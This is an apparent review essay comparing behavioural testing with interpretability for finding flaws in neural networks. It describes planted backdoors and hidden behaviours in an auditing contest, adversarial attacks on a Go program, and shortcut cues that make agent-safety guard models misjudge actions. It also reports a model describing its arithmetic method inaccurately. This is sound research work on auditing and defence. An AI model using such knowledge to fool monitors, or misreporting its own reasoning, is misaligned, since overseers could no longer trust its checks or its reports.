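*Who's the Evil Twin?* (Balappanawar, Vattikuti et al., 2025) describes a contest in which one team trained pairs of models and altered one in each pair. The other team had to identify the altered model and say what was wrong with it. The website of ICML, a machine-learning conference, lists a version of the study as *Differential Auditing for Undesired Behavior*.

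In the first round, the models sorted small pictures into ten categories. The altered ones answered "truck" about 90% of the time when a small red triangle appeared in the top left corner. On normal pictures, the two models in each pair differed in accuracy by only 0.4% on average.

The investigators received hints in stages. They learned that someone had tampered with the training data, that feature maps might be worth examining, and how the average colours had changed. The most useful hint was that trucks made up 28% of the altered training data instead of 10%.

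Their most successful method was an adversarial attack, which changes every pixel slightly in the direction that most favours a chosen wrong answer. The investigators judged whichever model was easier to mislead to be the altered one. Without hints, they were right for 82% of the pairs. After the hint about trucks, they aimed the attack only at "truck" and were right every time. But the attack never reconstructed the red triangle, so it didn't show them what would trigger the altered model.

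The internal methods did worse. A crosscoder, which described both models' activity with one set of features, identified the altered model in 9 of 15 pairs. Random guessing would do at least that well about 30% of the time. A pixel-map method was right for 11 of 15 pairs, a result that guessing would equal or beat about 6% of the time. A third method, which looked for the changes to internal activity that most affect the output, was right for only 43% of 50 pairs. The crosscoder was at a particular disadvantage because the two models in each pair were trained separately from scratch, and their internal features had little in common. It might do better if one model were a lightly modified copy of the other.

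The attack also identified the altered models in the second round, which is unsurprising because the flaw in that round was a weakness to adversarial attacks.

The other four rounds used language models, and no single method worked across them. In one, the model had secret instructions and invented personal data about its user. The investigators got it to reveal the full instructions, without any hints, by prompting it to continue a private "scratchpad". In another, the model had learned to claim that incurable diseases were curable. When the investigators followed a hint to ask for a story about a person with cancer, the altered model tended to write happy endings. The crosscoder gave only weak evidence, and the investigators never worked out the full flaw.

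A third language model promoted Tide, a brand of detergent. When the investigators asked it about laundry, it made up companies with Tide in their names. Analysis of attention heads led to the finding that emojis also set off the promotion, but the crosscoder and several other internal methods produced nothing useful. The last model had lost its knowledge of Harry Potter. The investigators discovered this by comparing the probabilities the two models assigned to various book titles, but only after a strong hint.

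## Wrong algorithms exposed by behavioural tests alone

In the contest between altered models and their twins, the investigators found several planted flaws just by giving the language models the right prompts. Testers have also exposed wrong algorithms that nobody planted, without studying the models' internals. In a few of these cases, the testers or other researchers later looked inside the models, which shows what internal analysis added once the flaw was known.

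### Sentences that share their words

A common task for language models is to decide whether one sentence follows from another. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models were answering "yes" whenever all the words of the second sentence appeared in the first. That shortcut correctly gives "yes" when the first sentence is "The judge was paid by the actor" and the second is "The actor paid the judge". It also gives "yes", wrongly, when the first sentence is changed to "The actor was paid by the judge", which has the same words in a different order.

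The suspicion came from the models' training data, MNLI, a collection of 392,702 sentence pairs. Of these, 2,158 supported the shortcut and only 261 contradicted it. Of the 261, 133 were weak evidence against the shortcut because the first sentence contained a negation that the second lacked, as in "I don't care" and "I care", so a model could handle them with another shortcut.

The researchers built a dataset called HANS by writing 30 sentence templates and generating 1,000 pairs from each. Half the pairs agree with the shortcut and half contradict it. Some contradict narrower versions of it, such as assuming that a sentence implies any unbroken run of its own words. For example, "The doctor near the actor danced" contains "the actor danced" but doesn't imply it. The researchers excluded sentences like "The book read the student", which a model could reject as absurd without comparing the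 two sentences in the pair.

All four models tested on HANS had scored well on ordinary data, with BERT the highest at about 84%. On HANS, the models were nearly always right when the shortcut gave the right answer. When it gave the wrong answer, they were right less than 10% of the time in most cases, although guessing would have scored 50%. BERT was wrong on every pair in which the subject and object were swapped.

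HANS is also fairly hard for people. Online workers scored 76% on a sample of it, but they did about equally well when the right answer was "yes" (75%) and when it was "no" (77%). Nearly all the models' errors were in the same direction, which is much better evidence of a shortcut than a low score alone.

Adding 30,000 similar pairs to the training data greatly improved most of the models' scores on HANS. This worked less well on types of sentence that the researchers had held back from the added pairs. In that test, BERT got 0% on pairs where a passive first sentence did imply the second. It had probably learned another shortcut from the added examples, which was to answer "no" whenever the first sentence was passive.

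Internal analysis came later and added little to the diagnosis. Juneja and colleagues sorted copies of BERT by their weights, but they still needed sentences of this kind to interpret the result.

### Opponents trained to beat a Go program

In the board game Go, players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture groups of stones by surrounding them. KataGo, a free program, plays far better than any human. It combines a neural network with a search of future moves, and the number of "visits" measures how much it searches before each move.

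Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, looked for weaknesses in KataGo without a theory of what they would find. They trained an adversary network by having it play against a fixed copy of KataGo. The first adversary learned to trick KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. Training it took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo, but the trick worked only when KataGo did little or no searching. The researchers blocked the trick with a simple rule about passing and trained another adversary.

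Training the new adversary took 14% as much compute as training KataGo, or about six years on a single V100 chip. The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. When KataGo used ten million visits per move, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games.

The adversarial program that beats KataGo plays Go badly enough that a novice can beat it. It wins by leading KataGo into building a group of stones that closes into a ring, then slowly surrounding the ring. KataGo typically estimates its own chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before it loses the ring. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the strategy from records of these games and then, without computer help, won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo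 bot online.

The adversary had more access than an ordinary opponent. It could run KataGo's network on any position and used the resulting move probabilities to predict KataGo's replies. It also practised against earlier versions that KataGo's developers had published. But it never saw the weights or the internal activity, so the search was black-box. The expert who copied the strategy needed no access beyond playing games.

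Wang and colleagues then studied the flaw using pairs of almost identical positions. In one pair, changing the colour of a single stone broke the ring but left the best moves and the fate of every group the same. Yet many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently. This counterfactual edit is the clearest evidence that the ring itself causes the misjudgement, and it requires only the network's outputs.

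The activity in KataGo's network for the two positions differed most in a few of the 256 channels in layer 26. A control pair in which the ring was already broken did not show this difference, and training KataGo on ring positions changed the same channels. The researchers warn that these channels may only reflect a problem that starts in earlier layers. They did not intervene on the channels, so the analysis identifies activity associated with the flaw but does not explain why KataGo misjudges rings.

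Repairing the flaw has been difficult. In December 2022, KataGo's developer set 0.08% of its practice games to start from ring positions, and the adversary gradually stopped winning. After more training, the adversary won 47% of games at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) tested this defence and two others. A new adversary won 56% of games at 65,536 visits against a KataGo network from May 2024 that had practised ring positions for more than a year. The second defence was nine rounds of training in which attacker and defender took turns. The final defender could beat the earlier adversaries, but a new one, trained with less than 5% of the defender's compute, won 81% of games against it at 512 visits. The third defence was a Go program trained with a transformer in place of KataGo's convolutional network, which combines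 information from small patches of the board. Ring attacks also beat this program, so the researchers could rule out the convolutional design as the sole cause without interpreting either network.

People find the successful ring attacks much alike and equally easy to avoid. The programs seem to have learned to handle particular versions of the attack but not to judge rings in general. A mechanistic account of how the network decides that a group is safe might suggest a better repair, and Wang and colleagues propose trying the channels in layer 26. None of the defences that Tseng and colleagues tested used such an account.

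### Binding sites that should no longer bind

Many drugs work by fitting into a pocket on a protein. Co-folding models predict a protein's shape and the position of a small molecule, called a ligand, that binds to it. The intended algorithm would follow the physics of binding, in which opposite charges attract and two atoms can't occupy the same space. But these models learn from known structures, so they could also do well by reproducing arrangements similar to those in their training data.

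*Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics* (2025) tested co-folding models by altering the amino acids that line the pocket, or the chemical groups on the ligand, until binding there became physically implausible. The models still tended to put the ligand in the pocket, despite clearly unfavourable charges or a lack of room. They responded somewhat to the changes, as the ligand sometimes moved partly out of place.

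Unlike with most counterfactual edits, the tester here may know only that the old answer has become implausible, because nobody has measured where the ligand would go instead. The test is therefore convincing for drastic changes but less so for subtle ones. It also doesn't show what the models are doing. They may have memorised particular structures, or may find pockets from the protein's overall shape and ignore the chemistry. Internal analysis might distinguish these explanations, but a chemist can already conclude from the test that the models are unreliable for heavily altered binding sites.

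*Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance* (2026) reports a related problem in models that predict a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence, where the predicted shape can stay the same despite edits to the sequence that should disrupt it. Choosing such edits takes expert knowledge, although a pipeline called CHIVE now automates counterfactual edits for language models.

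### Giving an orbit model a new task

Johannes Kepler worked out that planets move in ellipses long before Isaac Newton explained why. Kepler's laws predict a planet's position, but they don't give the force acting on it. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* whether a network that predicts orbits learns anything like Newton's laws. They trained a transformer on ten million simulated sequences of planets orbiting a sun. Its predictions were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is an exact fit.

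Either kind of knowledge would be enough to predict positions, so the researchers gave the model a new task. They fine-tuned it (trained it a little further) to output the force on each planet in our solar system, with 1% of the true forces as examples. If the model already relied on Newton's laws, it should have been able to work out the rest, but its force predictions were poor.

They then fine-tuned it on 10,000 solar systems and used a program to search for the formula that best matched the strength of the forces it predicted. Newton's law is

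F ∝ m₁m₂/r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was close to Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance at all. When the researchers gave a comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same procedure recovered Newton's law for every sample.

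A similar test on the board game Othello gave a better idea of what a network had learned instead. The researchers fine-tuned a network trained to predict moves so that it output the whole board. It often got the board wrong, but the wrong board frequently had the same legal moves as the real one. The network seemed to track only as much of the board as it needed to predict legal moves.

These tests require retraining the model but not interpreting its internals. In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue that the retraining caused the failure. They repeated the orbit experiment without changing the trained model, fitting a linear readout (a weighted sum of the model's internal activity) to the true force. On 50 test sets with unfamiliar conditions, the readout had a correlation of 0.91 with the force, compared with 0.45 for a readout from the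 raw positions and 0.05 for the fine-tuned model. Every star in the fine-tuning data had the same mass. The neurons that fine-tuning changed most had become less informative about speed and distance.

This is a fair criticism of the fine-tuning test, because narrow training data can damage what a model has already learned. But the readout doesn't show that the original model used Newton's law. The force on a planet is proportional to its acceleration, and anyone can estimate the acceleration from three successive positions a short time Δt apart:

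a ≈ (xₜ₊₁ − 2xₜ + xₜ₋₁)/Δt².

A model that predicts the next position accurately, whatever method it uses, therefore holds much of the information a readout needs. Internò and colleagues' theory for their method is consistent with this, since it derives a good readout from accurate prediction.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, examined the model that Vafa and colleagues had released and found a more basic problem. The model receives each coordinate as one of 7,000 numbered bins, and it had learned only roughly which bins are next to each other. The best linear fit from its internal codes to the true coordinates had an R² of 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds. The researchers argue that without a good map of space, the model can't reliably compute distances, let alone gravity. They acknowledge that it might store the map in a form that a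 linear readout would miss.

They also trained new models on simpler orbits, using exact coordinates instead of bins. In models given the last 100 positions, the shape of the ellipse could be read out with an R² of about 0.998 and the force with an R² of about 0.9. In models given only two positions, the R² was about 0.9 for the ellipse and 0.999 for the force. The force could therefore be read fairly easily even from models that probably fit ellipses, which is another reason not to treat a readout as proof that a model uses Newton's law. The ellipse models also predicted orbits more accurately, so a developer who chose by prediction error would pick the less Newtonian ones.

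Internal analysis contributed more here than for HANS or Go. It suggested why the original model failed and what to change in training. But the evidence for ellipse fitting comes from the new models, and the researchers had to decide in advance which quantities to look for.

### X-rays from another hospital

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers reported that neural networks could detect the disease accurately in chest X-rays. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) found that such networks failed in new hospitals because they relied on image features unrelated to the disease. They blame the way researchers had collected the training images, which made shortcuts very easy to learn. For example, if most images of infected patients come from one group of hospitals and most other images from another, a network can score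 well by recognising the hospital.

An out-of-distribution test revealed the drop in accuracy at a new hospital, which shows that something is wrong but not what. Image explanations, including pixel maps, helped to identify the cause. *Image Embeddings Extracted from CNNs Outperform Other Transfer Learning Approaches* reports that the networks relied on markers showing the left and right sides of the body, other annotations and the borders of the images. *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19* adds that the researchers also used generative networks, which learn to produce realistic images.

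Explanations can also help when testing at a new hospital doesn't expose the flaw. DeGrave and colleagues warn that testing on outside data is not enough to show that a network relies on signs of disease. If two hospitals both use the same marker mainly for their sickest patients, a network that relies on the marker will do well at both.

A highlighted marker suggests but doesn't prove that the network relies on it, since Adebayo and colleagues found that pixel maps can highlight a tag the network doesn't rely on. Covering the marker and checking whether the answer changes would give better evidence. A tester who knew where the images came from could also have found the problem without any explanation methods, by blacking out the lungs and checking whether the network still told the two groups apart.

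### Right once but not every time

A tester can also look for inconsistency instead of a particular shortcut. For example, a model might answer 97% of the questions on an easy exam correctly on a single try, but get all five close variants right for only 86% of them.

A drop like this can happen without a wrong algorithm. If the model uses the right method for every question but slips at random 3% of the time, its chance of being right on all k independent tries is 0.97ᵏ, or about 86% for five tries. If it failed on the same 3% of questions every time, its score would stay at 97% no matter how many times they were repeated. The drop therefore shows that the model doesn't always fail on the same items, but its failures could vary because of chance or small differences between the variants.

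To find out which, a tester can repeat each variant many times. If a model gets one wording right 20 times out of 20 and a trivially different wording wrong 20 times out of 20, its method depends on something that should not matter. If it gets both right 19 times out of 20, random slips are enough to explain the errors. The errors still affect users, but looking for a hidden shortcut would probably be a waste of time.

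Some errors may come from wrong facts rather than a wrong method of reasoning. For example, a model can misread a picture and then apply the right method to what it misread.

### Cues in safety benchmarks

Random variation also complicates tests of guards, models that approve or block the actions of AI agents. In *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) audited three collections of agent records that researchers use to evaluate guards. They first checked whether crude rules could predict which records were labelled unsafe.

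In LinuxArena, attacks tended to have shorter commands than honest work, and a rule that used only average command length ranked a random attack above a random honest record 91% of the time. In a collection based on AgentDojo, a lookup table of the usual label for each tool scored 0.90 on F1, a measure that penalises both missed dangers and false alarms. Its score fell to about 0.50 on actions from a type of work that was not used to build it. Like the memorising model in the database study, the table did well without using the information the task was supposed to require.

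Such a rule shows only that a guard could pass the benchmark by a shortcut, so the auditors looked at the guards' decisions. AgentDojo's attacks wrap the attacker's text in a tag containing the word "INFORMATION". Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, acting as a guard, blocked 74% of safe actions when this tag appeared earlier in the record and 0.4% when it didn't. But records with the tag differ from the others in many ways, some of which could make a sensible guard more cautious.

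To isolate the effect of the tag, the auditors chose 64 actions, half of them safe, from records that contained it, and edited the records in three ways. One version changed the tag to "UNTRUSTED_EXTERNAL_CONTENT", another replaced the tool names with meaningless codes, and a third, the placebo, changed only the spacing. They ran each version three times, mixing the versions so that any drift in the model's behaviour would affect them all. Their results imply the following rates for Haiku.

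| Version of the record | Safe actions blocked |
|---|---|
| Original | 53% |
| Spacing changed | 50% |
| Tag reworded | 36% |
| Tool names replaced | 76% |
| Tag reworded and tool names replaced | 48% |

Haiku blocked every unsafe action in every version. Rewording the tag reduced false alarms by about 17 percentage points, far less than the 74-point gap between records with and without the tag. The new wording was, if anything, a clearer warning, so Haiku seems to have reacted to the original word. The auditors don't claim to have proved a shortcut, because nobody independently checked that the edits preserved the meaning, and a guard may have good reason to distrust a tool with a meaningless name.

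The effect was also specific to Haiku. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna blocked safe actions about 10 percentage points more often when the tag was present, but rewording the tag had no overall effect on its decisions. An auditor relying on the correlation alone would have wrongly suspected Luna. Rewording the tag changed 3 of 64 decisions by a compressed copy of TS-Guard, a model built for this job.

The 960 runs on Haiku cost $3.41. None of this required access to the guards' internals, and the audit included no internal analysis that could show why Haiku reacted to the word.

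### What the testers needed

In most of these cases, someone suspected the flaw before testing for it, based on information available without examining the model's internals. McCoy and colleagues counted examples in the training data. The chemists knew which arrangements of atoms were implausible, and the physics test drew on the history of astronomy. An informed tester could have had the same ideas, so even if an internal analysis had found one of these flaws, it would be hard to show that such a tester would have missed it.

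Nobody suspected KataGo's ring flaw. People had used the program since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of no one who had exploited the flaw. The search found it because partial successes led towards it. The adversary began by playing an early version of KataGo that moved without searching ahead, and it faced stronger opponents as it improved. About 40% of the way through training, it was winning with a related trick. It got KataGo to build large groups that were about to run out of free points next to them, only some of which were rings. Later it came to rely mainly on rings, and later still it learned to set traps far enough ahead to work against versions of KataGo that did search ahead.

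The cow classifier that fails on ear tag 4471 gives testers no partial successes to follow. Tag 4470 doesn't affect the answer, so a tester who tries it can't tell that it is close to the tag that does. A tester who doesn't already suspect ear tags also has no hypothesis to test. Internal analysis has the best chance of finding something that testing would miss when a flaw is of this kind.

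## Whether circuit explanations account for a model's errors

Internal analysis can reveal that ear tag 4471 makes the cow classifier fail only if the analysis includes the part of the network that detects the tag. Suppose an investigator works out a circuit for recognising cows by studying ordinary photographs. The tag detector is inactive on those photographs, so removing it makes no difference and the investigator leaves it out of the circuit. Given a photograph of a cow wearing the tag, the network outputs "no cow" but the circuit outputs "cow", so anyone who judged the network by its circuit would miss the error.

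Something similar happens with real circuits. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* compares circuits with the models they came from, separating the prompts each model gets right from those it gets wrong.

### Counting right and wrong answers separately

The main example is naming the recipient in a sentence, a standard task in circuit research. For instance, "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to" should continue with "Sara". The model is GPT-2 small, which has 144 attention heads. The researchers counted an error when the model gave the wrong name a higher score than the right one, which happened on 884 of 100,000 such prompts.

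Agreement on correct answers is how often the circuit gives the same answer as the model when the model is right. Agreement on errors is how often the circuit gives the same wrong answer when the model is wrong. A correct answer from the circuit where the model fails does not count as agreement, because the circuit is supposed to explain the model.

In 2022, other researchers worked out a 26-head circuit for this task by hand. The new study tested it alongside circuits from three automatic methods. The table gives the results when averages over other prompts replaced the activity outside each circuit.

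| How the circuit was found | Agreement on correct answers | Agreement on errors |
|---|---|---|
| By hand | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC (automatic) | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG (automatic) | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning (automatic) | 98.3% | 11.4% |

The usual score for a circuit compares its average margin between the two names with the model's. On that scale, where 1 is a perfect match, the hand-made circuit scored 0.956. Yet it gave the right name on about 85% of the prompts that the model got wrong. Its overall agreement with the model was roughly

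0.9912 × 99.5% + 0.0088 × 15.2% ≈ 98.8%.

A program that always gave the right name would agree with the model on 99.1% of the prompts, which is slightly better. So an explanation can have high overall agreement with the model without explaining any of its mistakes.

All three automatic methods missed most of the model's errors, even though they chose components by how closely the circuit's output probabilities matched the model's, whether the model was right or wrong. That criterion does not favour components that help with the task.

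### Why the model answers "Courtney"

On the sentence about the bone, GPT-2 small wrongly predicts "Courtney", while the hand-made circuit predicts "Sara". In the circuit, some early heads detect that "Courtney" occurs twice. Inhibition heads use this to steer a later group, the name movers, away from the repeated name, so they copy "Sara" to the output.

The researchers looked for omitted components that would make the circuit reproduce the model's mistakes. They considered 3,574 possible additions, each a single head at one position in the sentence. They ran a search on 42,584 prompts, including 463 that the model got wrong, which rewarded additions that reproduced errors and penalised those that spoiled correct answers or made the circuit much larger. The search selected 63 additions, more than twice the size of the original circuit.

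Some of the additions carry information about the object, here the bone. This information changes the signal from the inhibition heads, so the name movers attend more to Courtney and copy the wrong name. The heads already in the circuit therefore produce the error once they receive the missing input.

The model got 225 of 26,000 new prompts wrong. The original circuit reproduced 14.2% of these errors and the extended circuit reproduced 75.1%, which is 137 more errors. But the extended circuit matched 106 fewer of the model's correct answers, as agreement on them fell by 0.41 percentage points, from 99.34% to 98.93%. On another new sample of 5,200 prompts, this agreement fell by 0.85 points.

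Any large addition might have produced some errors by disturbing the circuit. Random additions with the same structure reproduced between 17% and 41% of the errors. Shifting the scores towards the repeated name, by an amount that lost the same number of correct answers, reproduced 20%. The chosen additions reproduced far more of the errors than either, which is good evidence that they contain something specific to these errors.

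The researchers then traced the 137 newly reproduced errors. They patched the changed signal from the inhibition heads into the original circuit's name movers, and this alone produced the wrong name on 120 of the 137 prompts. They then replaced the information about the object with information from a version of the sentence in which the object was a snack, which restored the right name on 107 prompts. When they repeated this but held the inhibition heads' output fixed, 68 of those corrections disappeared. Much of the object's influence evidently passes through these heads.

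Some errors arise in a second way, in which five heads in the first layer change how the model represents the correct name, making the name movers less likely to retrieve it. Patching in this change reproduced 35 of the 137 errors.

This explains real mistakes in detail, but the researchers needed hundreds of known mistakes to find the explanation. Running the model and checking its answers is also an easier way to find new mistakes than using the extended circuit. A general rule about which objects cause mistakes would be more useful, but the experiments don't show which properties of a bone matter. A tester could look for such a rule by changing the object in the prompt, without knowing about any of the heads.

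### Other tasks, and close calls

The gap between how well a circuit matches correct answers and errors is not always so large. In a second task, a small model reads the start of a Python function and a partly written description of its arguments, then chooses the next argument from 14 options. It is wrong 35% of the time. The EAP-IG circuit for this task matched 69.4% of the errors and only 65.6% of the correct answers, so it did not explain either especially well. Replacing the missing activity with learned constants instead of averages raised the match to 89.9% for correct answers and lowered it to 60.0% for errors. Which kind of answer a circuit explains better can therefore depend on how the investigator runs it.

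A shortage of errors can't fully explain why the circuits preserved correct choices better than wrong ones. GPT-2 small makes so few mistakes with names that the circuit-finding methods may have had too few examples of them, but the gap also appeared on hard science questions that Google's Gemma 2 often got wrong. Errors made up 38.4% of the examples used to find the Gemma 2 circuit. With 1% of the model's connections, that circuit preserved 80.3% of the correct choices and 54.4% of the wrong ones.

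Confidence explains part of the gap between agreement on correct answers and agreement on errors. If a model's two best options have almost equal scores, a slight disturbance can reverse their order, and errors often have such narrow margins. To control for this, the researchers paired each error with a correct answer that had a similar margin. A circuit with 2% of the connections in Meta's Llama 3.1 agreed with the full model on 80.0% of correct science answers overall but only 46.7% of the paired ones, which was lower than its 54.9% agreement on errors. The hand-made circuit for names, however, still matched 94.9% of the paired correct answers and only 14.8% of the errors.

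Giving errors more weight during the search improved the circuit's agreement with the model on errors but reduced it on correct answers. In one experiment with ACDC, the researchers raised the errors' share of the total weight to half. Agreement on errors rose from 9.3% to 37.0%, while agreement on correct answers fell from 98.7% to 91.0%. At GPT-2 small's error rate, the circuit would reproduce about 24 more errors in every 10,000 prompts, but over 750 fewer correct answers.

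### Earlier warnings

There were earlier signs that average scores conceal such failures. In 2024, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, looked for the inputs on which circuits differ most from their models. They took three published circuits and ran each on a million combinations of an ordinary prompt and a second prompt that supplied the replacement activity. They measured the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

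D = Σ M(k) log[M(k)/C(k)],

where M(k) and C(k) are the probabilities that the model and the circuit give to the word k. Identical outputs give zero.

For the circuit that names recipients, D averaged 5.15 but reached 14.64. The object in the worst cases was often a kiss or a necklace. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggested that parts of the model outside the circuit become active when the object is romantic. The later work on the bone fits this well, since it found heads omitted from the circuit that carry information about the object. The prompts used only eight objects, so other objects might have produced a higher D.

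The circuit for Python arguments had a different weakness. In seven of its ten worst cases, the replacement activity came from the same function, which had an argument called "file". The circuit tended to predict "file" even though the word was not in the prompt it was completing. A third circuit, which completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to 17" with a later year, performed much better. Even in its ten worst cases, its most likely answer matched the model's.

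Random sampling can also set an upper limit on these differences. About 1,050 independent samples are enough for 95% confidence that the limit covers 99% of cases. But GPT-2 small gets fewer than 1% of the recipient prompts wrong, so all of its errors could be among the cases the limit doesn't cover.

The way investigators run a circuit can even make it outperform its model. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) tested the recipient circuit on sentences where its supposed algorithm should fail. That algorithm lists the names, discards any that occur twice and outputs the one that is left. For example, a prompt can say that John and Mary went to the store and that Mary was happy, then end with "John gave a drink to". Both names then occur twice, so the algorithm has no name left to output. The table converts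 the average margin m between the names into a probability for the right one, using 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ).

| Times the recipient's name occurs | Full model | Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Once | 97% | 96% |
| Twice | 89% | 94% |
| Three times | 77% | 96% |

The full model's confidence in the right name drops sharply, but the circuit's hardly changes. Nainani and colleagues traced this to the replacement procedure. In the full model, the heads that detect repetition receive information about every name. The circuit keeps only their input from the second mention of the giver, here John, because the other inputs hardly mattered in the original sentences. The circuit can therefore suppress only John, which is correct here. An investigator who ran the circuit alone would have missed the drop in the full model's confidence.

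The description of the algorithm was more useful than the circuit itself, because it implies that repeating the recipient's name should hurt the model's performance. The circuit's discoverers had tried similar sentences on the full model, and its performance dropped. The internal account thus led to the discovery of a new behavioural weakness, though a milder one than the algorithm implies. An informed tester might also have found it, because choosing the name that occurs only once is an obvious shortcut for this task, and repeating the recipient's name is an obvious way to test for it.

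Researchers also simplify parts of a network to make them easier to interpret, with similar risks. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained two-layer transformers on strings with 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. Attention heads work by comparing lists of numbers, which the researchers compressed to as few as four dimensions. On familiar kinds of string, the simplified network still made nearly the same predictions as the original. On longer strings with new arrangements of brackets, the original stayed almost perfect, but the simplified network often made different predictions.

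Another simplification gave all of a head's attention to the single item with the highest weight. This version matched the original on new arrangements but slightly outperformed it on brackets nested more than ten deep, where the original was right only about 75% of the time. This mistake is more likely than the other one to harm an auditor, because it makes the network look more reliable than it is.

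Friedman and colleagues found a similar pattern in four-layer networks trained to complete Java code. The simplified versions matched the originals less well on JavaScript, PHP and Go. The gap was largest for tasks that depend on precise attention, such as copying a name from earlier in the code. For that task, simplifying one attention head reduced agreement to 75% on Java and to as little as 61% on another language. There was no clear gap on Java code with deeper nesting, possibly because code written by people contains other clues about which bracket comes next.

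### Brackets that language models fail to close

Some investigators have started from a known error and explained it. In *Failure by Interference*, Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025) studied seven language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The models had to finish lines of code such as "print(str(str(481", which needs three closing brackets. Each model represents a run of one to four closing brackets as a single unit of text, so it has to choose the right number in one step. All seven models were perfect when the answer was one or two. Most did badly with three or four, and every version of GPT-2 failed on all examples needing four.

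The researchers measured how much each head and neuron directly raises the score of each possible answer. To a good approximation, these contributions add up:

score of answer t = Σ hᵢ · uₜ,

where hᵢ is the activity that component i adds to the final result and uₜ is the model's list of weights for that answer.

Most components were accurate for only one of the four cases, and many raised the scores of wrong answers along with the right one. A few were reliable in several cases. One attention head in CodeLlama-7b was almost 100% accurate in all four, while the full model averaged 96%. That head attended mostly to the first function name whose bracket was still open. Rai and colleagues concluded that the models had sound mechanisms for the task, but that faulty ones often outweighed them.

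Suppose the reliable heads favour four brackets over three by 2 points, while the rest of the model favours three by 3 points. The model will write three. Multiplying the reliable heads' activity by 1.6 raises their contribution to 3.2 points, so the model will write four. The researchers' repair works this way, with multipliers between 1.1 and 2. Strengthening ten heads in GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2, raised its accuracy from 0% to about 100% for both three and four brackets. The repair strengthened the same heads whatever the right answer was, so it was not just a general push towards more brackets. It worked on every model except GPT-2 small, which still performed poorly on four.

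Boosting 20 heads did little harm to the larger models' general coding performance. On a standard test, CodeLlama's score fell from 30.5% to 29.9%, while Llama 2's rose from 11.6% to 17.1%. A similar repair improved some arithmetic, raising Pythia-6.9b's multiplication score from 14% to 35%, but GPT-2 XL's addition score stayed at zero.

Finding the whole circuit first did not improve the repair. Heads chosen by activation patching worked about as well in the larger models but failed in most of the smaller ones. In GPT-2 Medium, the original repair gave nearly 100% accuracy, but also strengthening five circuit heads that act earlier in the prompt reduced accuracy to 4%, so a component can matter for a task without being a good place to intervene.

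These experiments explain the errors better than a list of failed prompts could, and the repair strongly confirms the explanation. But behavioural studies had already reported that language models, including ones as capable as GPT-4, fail to balance brackets, so the analysis did not reveal the flaw first. It also did not predict a new kind of failure. The test was narrow too, because the prompts within each of the four cases differed only in a three-digit number. Rai and colleagues acknowledge that such artificial data may exaggerate how well the repair works.

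### Arithmetic without the school method

Language models' arithmetic also differs from what people learn at school. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied short calculations such as 226 − 68 in four models, including Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. They found many neurons that each implement a simple rule of thumb. One responds to subtractions with a result between 150 and 180 and raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others respond to features such as an even first number. No single rule determines the answer, but together they usually give the highest score to the right one, here 158.

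To check this, the researchers silenced the neurons for one rule at a time in Llama 3. On calculations where the rule applied, accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points. Silencing neurons from several relevant rules reduced accuracy much more than silencing the same number from irrelevant rules.

The study explains successes much better than failures. The researchers used only correctly answered calculations to find the circuit, so its score of 0.96 for matching the model doesn't measure how well it accounts for errors. They then compared 50 right answers with 50 wrong ones. On average, more neurons were relevant to the wrong answers than to the right ones, contrary to their suspicion that too few rules applied to the failed calculations. The neurons did give slightly less total support to the correct number when the model was wrong, but this comes close to restating that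 the model was wrong, and it doesn't predict which calculations will fail.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model released in 2024, adds 36 and 59. The model uses two parallel paths. One estimates that the sum is near 92, and the other uses a memorised table to work out that numbers ending in 6 and 9 have a sum ending in 5. Together they give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. Someone relying on that explanation would have misidentified the method that the internal analysis revealed.

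The model also uses the same memorised addition table when the text contains no explicit sum, such as when it predicts the year of volume 36 of a journal whose numbering implies a starting point of 1959. Replacing the entry for 6 + 9 with the one for 9 + 9 changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998, which confirms that the table affects the answer. However, Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they try.

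The two-path account explains a correct answer and also suggests a kind of error to look for. If the rough estimate were 89 instead of 92, the nearest number ending in 5 would be 85, and the answer would be wrong by ten. A tester could look for errors of this size without access to the model's internals, but might not think to do so without the account. The account would make a useful contribution if such errors proved common and testers had overlooked them.

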